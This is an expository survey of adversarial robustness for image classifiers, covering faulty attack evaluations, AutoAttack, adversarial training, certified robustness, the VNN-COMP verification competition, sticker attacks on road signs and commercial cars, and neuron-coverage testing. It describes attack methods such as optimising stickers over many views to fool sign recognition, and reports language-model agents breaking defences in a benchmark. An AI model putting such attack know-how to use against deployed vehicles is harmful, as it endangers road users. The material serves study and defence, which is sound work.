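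Some results are a sign that the attack is faulty. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps, which has probably got stuck.
- An attack without the gradient beats one that uses it, although the second attacker knows more. Images prepared on another model cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while its inventors' own gradient attack left it at 80%.
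- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger perturbation budget does not make the attack much more successful.
- With an unlimited budget, the attack still fails on some images.

One of the thirteen defences showed the last kind of sign. Its inventors tested it on handwritten digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, with an attack budget of 0.5, and accuracy did not drop to zero. An attacker with that budget can turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier could do better than guess.

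The absence of such signs is weaker evidence. Tramèr and colleagues found none in the original tests of the detector that adds noise, but the detector still failed completely.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expert work, and results from different attacks are hard to compare. Croce and Hein addressed this in 2020 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the tester:

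- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent with a step size that adjusts automatically, applied to the usual training loss.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, which divides one difference between raw scores by another. Multiplying all the scores by 100 cancels out, so the trick behind defensive distillation has no effect on it.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class.
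- Square Attack uses no gradient. It tries random changes in square patches and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than earlier tests had in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

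RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. All models in a category are tested on the same dataset with the same perturbation budget. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is somewhat stronger than a single good one. In the study by Reznik and colleagues, the weakest ImageNet classifier had an accuracy of 46.5% under 100 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The strongest had 63.9% and 62.3%.

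Tramèr and colleagues think no automatic procedure, such as running a fixed set of attacks, can replace attacks adapted to each defence, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. Later results that Talluri collects support them. One newer attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, also looked strong until researchers correctly computed the gradient through the generator, much as had happened to PixelDefend in 2018. A low score under AutoAttack is therefore good evidence that a defence is weak, but a defence with a high score may still fail against an attack designed for it.

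The leaderboard also covers only one kind of change at a time. Talluri cites a comparison of 16 models under nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack for each model was below random guessing.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it in 2017, looks for parameters that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

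minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in A(x) of J(θ, x′, y) ]

A(x) contains every image within ε of x. The attacker seeks the inner maximum, and the developer seeks the outer minimum. The formula has the same structure as the error under attack, but uses the loss J instead of the count of mistakes, because J changes smoothly enough for gradient methods to work.

No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it. For each batch of images, the computer runs a few steps of projected gradient descent to find altered versions with a high loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those versions. As the network changes, the old alterations become less effective, so the computer has to find new ones for the next batch. With three attack steps, as in the models that Reznik and colleagues tested, each update takes about four gradient calculations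 instead of one.

Adversarial training is only as good as the attack used in training. Under the same strong attack, thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, whereas adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The encoding had weakened the attack during training, so the network never learned to resist a better one. Even TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, can hide its gradients under some settings, according to work that Talluri cites. The protection also depends on the threat model. Athalye and colleagues note that training against attacks that limit the change to each pixel gives only limited robustness to attacks under other limits.

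Within those limits, adversarial training has improved steadily. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best robust accuracy rose from 47% in 2018 to just over 75% in 2024. An ordinary network scores close to zero on the same test.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them with other robust models, so a reader cannot tell how much the defence has reduced clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in three of its four categories.

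| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 20.95 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 12.2 |

CIFAR-100 has tiny images like those in CIFAR-10, but a hundred classes. The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models on unaltered images is smallest on CIFAR-10, but even there the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary one (6.4% against 0.5%).

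Whether this is worth it depends on how often someone attacks. Suppose that a share q of all inputs are adversarial, that the ordinary model gets all of those wrong, and that every mistake costs the same. With g for the gap and r for the robust accuracy, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall once

q > g / (g + r)

That is about 7% of inputs for CIFAR-10, 16% for ImageNet and 32% for CIFAR-100. Few services face attacks on that scale. The robust model can still be the better choice if a mistake caused by an attacker does far more damage than an accidental one.

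Part of the gap comes from comparing different designs, since the best ordinary models often have architectures that researchers rarely use for adversarial training. Bunzel therefore also compares robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture where published figures exist. Across all robust models, this shrinks the average gap from 12.0 to 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, from 29.5 to 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and from 17.9 to 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 figure rests on only ten models. The ordinary accuracies come from many sources with different training methods, so these numbers are estimates, not controlled measurements, of the accuracy lost by making a model robust.

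The loss of clean accuracy that comes with making models robust has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The comparison includes no models newer than 2024, so the loss may differ for later methods.

### Language models as attackers

If a shortage of expert labour limits adaptive testing, an AI agent might supply that labour. An agent here is a language model that can read files, write and run code, and use the results to decide what to do next. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of 75 defences and asked for altered images that would fool the defences. Twenty-four defences came from a self-study course with deliberately clean code, and the other 51 were real research code. To find those 51, the researchers searched more than 600,000 papers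 and kept a varied set that they could still get to run. An attack counted as successful if it brought a classifier's accuracy below half its original level.

| Language model | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |

The paper gives the 13% as 6 of 51 in one place and 9 of 51 in another, but the difference between results on the exercises and on real code is large either way. Results on the exercises also didn't predict which model would do better on real defences, since the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on the exercises but better on the real defences.

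The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, obtained a gradient for 22, carried out a successful single-step attack on 13, and carried out a successful many-step attack on 11. Many failures had little to do with security. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. Other failures came from the problem that had misled the defences' inventors, a gradient that existed but pointed in a useless direction. The agents never found the right repair for this problem.

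Some of the 75 defences already had published attacks, which the models may have been trained on. This probably did not inflate the results much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper hardly improved its success rate. The attempts cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence, so even a modest success rate would make agents useful for a first check. Much stronger language models have since replaced the two tested, so the 2025 figures probably understate what agents can do now.

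## Image classifiers with a proven limit on manipulation

A classifier that does well under AutoAttack may still fail against a different attack. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a classifier's answer for a particular image, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which such a proof exists. For the same model and limit,

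certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The gap between the outer two figures can be large. It consists of images on which every attempted attack failed but nobody has proved that all attacks must fail. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of one family of certified networks, notes that the best attack-tested accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes without any certificate.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

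The simplest certificate comes from randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the answer that f gives most often. Earlier researchers had proved that g resists small changes, but their limits were lower than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the exact limit in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

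Let pA be the probability that f gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. An attacker who adds a change δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Cohen and colleagues worked out which f would lose the most votes, and it turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even then, the winning answer keeps a share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

where ‖δ‖₂ is the overall size of the change, from here on called its length. The answer keeps its majority while this share is above one half, so no change shorter than

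R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

can alter it. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16. A change of length 1.0 leaves the winner at least 63% of the votes, and a change of length 1.16 could bring it down to 50%. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it works for networks of any size.

A radius of 1.16 covers only small changes to an image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps each. But an ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values. Shifting all of them by one step, roughly the change that made a classifier label the panda a gibbon, produces a change of length 1.5, which exceeds the radius.

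### What 100,000 votes can prove

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a lower bound on pA that is too high at most 0.1% of the time. If 99,000 copies get the same answer, the bound is about 0.989 instead of 0.99, which lowers R from 1.16 to 1.15.

Now suppose that all 100,000 copies get the same answer. The true pA might still be slightly below 1, since a classifier with probability p of giving that answer produces a unanimous vote with probability p¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives

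pA ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

and R = 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.9. No image can get a larger radius at this noise level, even if f gives the same answer everywhere and the true radius is infinite. A million unanimous votes would raise the cap only to about 2.2.

Because of statistical error, each run of the procedure has up to a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate. A tester who runs it once on each of 10,000 images can therefore expect up to ten false certificates. The 0.1% limit no longer holds if the tester reruns the procedure on the same image and keeps the largest radius.

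The certificate also describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, but a quick answer has to come from a limited number. On a 2019 graphics card, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The fast version abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays within the radius cannot make another answer win the ideal vote, but can bring the vote close enough to a tie that the classifier abstains.

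Noise also reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images to limit this loss, but their ImageNet classifier was 67% accurate at σ = 0.25 and only 44% accurate at σ = 1.0. An ordinary network of the same design is about 76% accurate.

### An interval through two neurons

Verification programs examine the network itself instead of wrapping it in a vote. Take a network with two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

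h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

z = h₁ − h₂ − 0.7

The classifier outputs "cat" if z is positive and "dog" otherwise. For an image with both values at 0.5, h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and z = 0.3, so the output is "cat".

If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.05, both values stay between 0.45 and 0.55. Then h₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1, h₂ is between 0 and 0.1, and z is at least 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.7 = 0.1. Because z is always positive, the classifier answers "cat" for every permitted image. This calculation covers infinitely many images without testing each one.

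With a budget of 0.1, the same method fails. The bounds h₁ ≥ 0.8 and h₂ ≤ 0.2 give only z ≥ −0.1. No image reaches −0.1, because h₁ is lowest when both values are 0.4 and h₂ is highest when x₁ is 0.6, and x₁ can't be both at once. The interval method bounds each neuron separately, so it doesn't account for their shared inputs.

A better method keeps track of the inputs by replacing each bend with a straight line. When x₁ − x₂ is between −0.2 and 0.2, h₂ never exceeds 0.5 · (x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Substituting this line gives

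z ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.8 ≥ 0

which is closer but still doesn't prove that z is positive. Splitting the problem at the bend settles it:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.7 ≥ 0.1.
- If x₁ > x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = 2x₂ − 0.7 ≥ 0.1.

Interval and straight-line bounds are conservative, so they may fail to certify an image that is safe. Splitting the problem into cases, according to which side of its bend each neuron is on, can make the method exact. But each neuron that could be on either side doubles the number of cases, and 20 such neurons give more than a million. Branch-and-bound programs therefore compute a quick bound for each case and split only the cases that the bound fails to settle.

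The leading program of this kind is α,β-CROWN. It uses straight-line bounds and adjusts the lines by gradient ascent to make the bounds as tight as possible (the α). It also uses the assumption behind each split, such as x₁ ≤ x₂, when computing the bounds (the β). It runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

### The 2026 verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared such programs in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs, a property the outputs should have, and a time limit. A program gets 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 programs on a main track of 3,373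 tasks. The table shows the top four and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that runs a gradient attack and then tries straight-line bounds without splitting.

| Program | Counterexamples found | Properties proven | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |

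SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the difficulty is evidently in proving that no counterexample exists, which attack-based testing does not attempt.

α,β-CROWN's team had already won four years in a row by 2024, according to Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, and it won again in 2025 and 2026. The runner-up is more surprising. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding agent, and it came within 3% of the winner's score.

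### Wrong answers from verifiers

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that computes it. The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a task in advance, so they discover a false proof only when another program produces a valid counterexample. A mistake that all the programs share therefore earns each of them 10 points. Some tasks avoid this problem. For example, Edoardo Manino proposed a set of 100 tasks that encode logic puzzles, whose answers are known from how he constructed them.

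Some wrong answers are invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. Agate, which came last in 2026 with 955 wrong answers, had a last-minute bug that made it report such counterexamples. They are easy to catch by running the network on the reported input. There is no equally simple check for a false proof, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring programs to supply their proofs as well as a long-term goal.

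Many proofs treat the network as exact arithmetic, but computers round intermediate results, and different hardware can round differently. In 2025, the competition's organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The tolerance raised the number of answers counted as wrong from 62 to 495, because each newly accepted counterexample could contradict another program's claim to have proven the property.

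SobolBox accounted for 437 of the 495. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proven if none of those outputs violates it. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In effect, SobolBox reports failed attacks as proofs. A change in the sixth decimal place overturned hundreds of these answers.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within a small tolerance still earns points but no longer counts against a program that claims a proof. This compromise is fair to the competitors, but it does not determine what the network will do on a given machine when an input is that close to the boundary.

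### Certified accuracy in 2019 and now

A third approach is to design the network so that a small change to the image can change its output only slightly. If a change of length d in the image can move a score by at most K · d, the network has a Lipschitz constant of K, and an image with score s keeps its classification under every change shorter than |s| / K. The constant for a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, but this product is often far too high to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds layers from rotations and similar operations that preserve length, so each layer's constant is exactly 1 and so is the product. The resulting certificate needs no sampling and has no statistical error.

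In the table, "length" means a limit on the overall change to an image, and "per value" means a limit on the change to each pixel value. CNN-7 is a convolutional network that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easy to certify and submitted to the 2026 competition.

| Classifier | Data | Limit on the change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 (2019) | ImageNet | length 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
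| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 (2019) | ImageNet | length 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, σ = 1.0 (2019) | ImageNet | length 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| BRONet (2025) | ImageNet | length 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | length 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | length 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | length 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CNN-7 (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
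| CNN-7 (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 57.2% | 35.5% |

At length 1.0 on ImageNet, LipNeXt with two billion parameters certifies fewer images than smoothing did in 2019 with a far smaller network. In exchange, its guarantee has no statistical error. The smoothing figures come from 500 pictures, so the 49% has a margin of error of about four points either way, but sampling error cannot explain the 15-point difference. LipNeXt did gain eight points over the best earlier network of its kind at this length, and Hu and colleagues found that larger versions kept improving. *Lipschitz Thinking* also cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, each further five points would require doubling the data again.

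Adversarial training has reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack at the same budget of 8/255 as the last row. CNN-7's clean accuracy is 36 points lower, but its robust accuracy of 35.5% is proven. That figure is a lower limit on CNN-7's accuracy under any attack within the budget, whereas 75.28% is an upper limit for the adversarially trained model.

Computing time also limits the lower figure. In Kaulen's tests, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 pairings of an image with a network, and 5% remained undecided. At 2/255, the program certified 66.0% of images for the standard CNN-7 and ran out of time on 6.6%. For a wider version, it certified 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%. If all the undecided images were safe, the wider network would be more robust (74.6% against 72.6%), so certified accuracy alone doesn't establish which network is more robust.

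### What the proof leaves out

A certificate means that the answer stays the same within the certified radius, not that it is correct. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" has an infinite certified radius. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers because the test images have labels, but a user with a new photograph has no label to check. A mistaken diagnosis can therefore reach the user with a valid certificate.

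The proof for one image also does not extend to the next. Certified accuracy, like any test score, carries over to later images only if they come from the same distribution as the test images. A hospital with a new camera can still compute a valid radius for each photograph, but the radii may be smaller or more of the certified answers may be wrong. The proof also applies to the network as trained, even if someone planted a backdoor in it. Clean images can still be certified in that case, as long as the trigger changes them by more than the radius.

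The choice of distance measure also limits the guarantee. Moving a picture sideways by a few pixels hardly matters to a person, but it can change thousands of values and so exceed any radius in the table. Verifiers can handle other kinds of change if they are described mathematically, but so far only when the changes are tiny. One set of tasks in the competition covers movements of an indoor camera, with limits such as a hundredth of a millimetre of travel or 0.00025 degrees of rotation.

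*Position* (2025) concludes that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and these gaps are good reasons to agree. The argument for partial guarantees is that many defences looked strong until a new attack broke them. Cohen and colleagues present certificates as a way to end this cycle. A correct proof still holds when somebody invents a better attack. Security engineers can also use it to identify which changes need no further testing and concentrate on the rest.

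Guarantees are most complete for networks with few inputs. Some networks in the competition help control simple machines whose state is described by two to six numbers. For these, a verifier can try to prove that a safety property holds in every state within fixed bounds, not just near a few test examples. The network under test then includes equations for how the machine moves, so the proof applies to the real machine only to the extent that those equations are accurate.

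## Altered road signs and the testing of driving systems

The attacks described so far change the pixel values of a digital image. Someone who wants to mislead a car usually can't edit the images from its camera, but can put stickers on a road sign. The alteration must still work after it is printed and when the camera views it from many distances and angles.

### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tried to make classifiers classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They trained one classifier on 17 common US signs, which reached 91% accuracy on its test set, and another on German signs with US stop signs added, which reached 95.7%. The researchers had white-box access to both.

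The researchers chose where to put the stickers by first computing an alteration of the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. They then recomputed the alteration for those places only, in shapes that resembled graffiti or abstract art, because people tend to ignore vandalism on road signs.

In the laboratory test, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. For the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, filmed the approach from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the speed limit the researchers had chosen.

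| Alteration | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers, abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers, graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | not tested |
| Stickers, abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand before classifying it. With rougher, partly random crops, the art stickers made the US classifier output the chosen speed limit only 70% of the time, and the German one 60%. The classifiers were still wrong 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

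### How one alteration survives many views

An alteration computed for a single photograph often stops working when the camera moves, because fine details blur or shift. Eykholt and colleagues therefore looked for one alteration δ that works on average over many views:

minimise over δ: λ · ‖M·δ‖ + N(δ) + average over views i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\* )

M restricts the change δ to the sticker areas, λ sets the penalty for large changes, and N(δ) penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign at a particular distance, angle and lighting, and Tᵢ moves the stickers to match that view. The loss J is small when the classifier f gives the chosen wrong answer y\*. Some views were real photographs, and others were computer-made variations with different crops and brightness.

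Suppose a fine pattern gives the wrong answer a probability of 90% from nearby but only 5% at each of two greater distances. With a loss of −ln p, its average loss is about 2.0. A coarse pattern that reaches 60% at all three distances has an average loss of about 0.5, so minimizing the average loss favors the coarse pattern, although it is weaker up close.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls this method expectation over transformation and uses it to make solid objects that fool classifiers from a wide range of viewpoints.

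### Whether a moving car would be fooled

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) doubted that altered signs would matter on a road. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, they argued that an approaching car captures images of a sign from many distances and will read most of them correctly. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and tested them on YOLO, a detector. Unlike a classifier, which only labels the image it receives, a detector also has to find the objects in a scene.

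Under one many-step attack, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs from half a metre away, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had lost nearly all its effect. This is weaker evidence that distance defeats the attack than it seems, because YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres and the attack had few detections to prevent. The attacks were also computed for single images, and optimising them over many views directly addresses that weakness.

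The same team raised a second objection, which was harder to answer, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the pictures and videos from the stop-sign experiment, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Their explanation was that cropping by hand had removed most of the variation in scale and position, whereas a detector draws its own box around the sign, rather inaccurately, so the pattern can appear anywhere within the box. But the stickers had been designed for other models, so the test showed only that they did not transfer to these detectors, and the team did not claim that detectors were immune.

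Two months later, three of the four objectors reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) that they had fooled both detectors, but only by making large changes to the sign. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes stickers that fooled a newer version of YOLO in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors, but leaves moving vehicles as an open question. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial system in a real car under driving conditions. The attack did not require access to the system's model.

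### Tests on four commercial vehicles

A test on one car is weak evidence about other cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from leading US-market brands, all from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five functions to attack.

The researchers chose the three published attacks that had hidden signs from models other than the one each attack was designed for. These were RP2, the algorithm of Eykholt and colleagues, and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. Each attack used two surrogate models, giving 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and vehicle function. The researchers drove towards each altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car did not show the driver the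 sign when it should have.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful attacks each hid a stop sign from the same vehicle in all three runs, but neither could hide a speed limit sign from it. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the best results in the original papers, including a success against one commercial vehicle, but it failed against all four vehicles in this test.

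With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail in all three about one time in 20. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the code was not public, although their versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models the attacks were designed for. The 28 failures therefore show that these attacks do not transfer reliably, but they don't establish that any one of the vehicles is safe.

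### When the car remembers a sign

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign because they kept it in memory until they had passed its position.

This changes what an attacker has to achieve. To hide a sign, the attack must work during the whole approach, since a single second of correct detection is enough for the car to remember it. To make a false sign appear, the attack needs to work only once. If an approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch j with probability fⱼ, then

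P(hide the sign) = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

P(make a false sign appear) = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

If the attacker succeeds 50% of the time in each of five stretches, they hide a sign 3.1% of the time and make a false one appear 96.9% of the time. An average over frames would be 50% in both cases.

Wang and colleagues used these formulas to recalculate the success rates of the three hiding attacks on the academic detectors they were designed for. RP2 fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%, and FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%. These figures may be too low, because multiplying the probabilities treats the stretches as independent, and a sticker that fools a camera in one second is probably more likely to fool it in the next.

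The researchers suggest that memory of signs may be a major reason attacks failed on real cars. It cannot be the only reason, because the car that showed no such memory resisted all six attacks on it, while both successful attacks were on a car that does remember signs. Differences between the cars' recognition models probably matter at least as much. The vehicle tests covered only hiding attacks, so they do not show whether false-sign attacks, which memory makes easier, would fool these cars.

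### Corrupted images and metamorphic tests

Cars encounter fog and dirty lenses far more often than they encounter attackers. A corruption test adds fog, blur or glare to images at several strengths and measures how quickly a model's accuracy falls. Ovadia and colleagues used similarly distorted images to test calibration. A corruption test tries only the disturbances on its list and does not search for the most harmful one.

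It also needs a right answer for each image. For steering, several angles may be acceptable on the same stretch of road, so a tester may not have a single right answer to compare with. A metamorphic test instead checks how the model's answers to two related inputs should relate to each other. Adding light fog to a scene, for example, should leave the steering angle almost unchanged:

| θ(foggy) − θ(clear) | ≤ 2°

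Suppose a model steers 4.0° to the right on a clear frame. If it steers 4.9° to the right on the foggy version, the difference is 0.9° and the model passes. If it steers 3.0° to the left, the difference is 7.0° and the tester has found a fault without knowing the ideal angle.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the test only checks that the two answers are close to each other. If the road called for 12° to the right, answers of 4.0° and 4.9° would both be badly wrong and still pass. The tester also has to make sure the relation is true. Thick fog should not change the steering angle, but it should make the car slow down, so applying the same relation to speed would penalise a model that behaves sensibly.

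A tool called DeepTest generates such pairs by shifting, rotating and otherwise transforming road images. Another, DeepRoad, uses an image generator to turn a clear scene into a rainy or snowy one. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes both tools and reports that DeepRoad's images exposed new faulty behaviour.

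### Neuron coverage

Software engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. This works badly for a neural network, because almost any input runs every line. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input / all neurons

DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs that make them disagree and also activate neurons that earlier inputs did not. When the networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so nobody has to label the input.

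Coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, one input pushes four neurons above a threshold of 0 but only one above 0.75, so coverage falls from 67% to 17%. Across the eight networks they studied, average coverage was 86% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75. The choice of threshold may explain why published figures differ so much. *DeepXplore* reports that all 10,000 test digits in MNIST covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, whereas *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost all neurons.

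Harel-Canada and colleagues found that higher coverage did not reliably reveal more faults. They modified two standard attacks by adding a term that rewarded activating more neurons, and produced 2,095 sets of altered images. They counted each image that fooled a network as a detected fault. Only two of 64 comparisons between coverage and faults showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. As they increased the weight of the coverage term from zero to its maximum, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

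This is good evidence against using coverage as a target when generating tests. It is weaker evidence against using coverage to choose among ordinary photographs, since an attack that must also meet a second goal will often do worse at its first. The researchers do not call coverage useless.

One response was Neural Coverage (NLC), a measure that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023 as an improvement. It drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower the score. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring inputs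 that do not raise the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same ImageNet images changed the score by up to 10.4%.

Kim and colleagues also offer a partial defence of coverage. In ordinary software, one test that exposes a bug may cover little code, so coverage and fault-finding are different qualities. They object that most studies count only adversarial examples as faults and leave out programming mistakes and bad training settings. They want coverage measures judged on many kinds of fault, including real ones, but the field still lacks a comprehensive collection of those. High coverage is therefore no reason to trust a driving system, though low coverage may point to something the tests have missed.

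### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A detector is one component of a driving system. If it misses a sign, whether the vehicle fails depends on the software that tracks objects, plans a route and controls the brakes, and often on a human driver. *SoK* (2022), a survey of 63 studies of attacks and defences for the AI in driving systems, found that 90.5% tested a component and only 25.4% tested a whole system in some form. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) ran three attacks on four detectors with the rest of the driving software included, and found that limitations in the earlier attacks keep them from having much effect on the vehicle.

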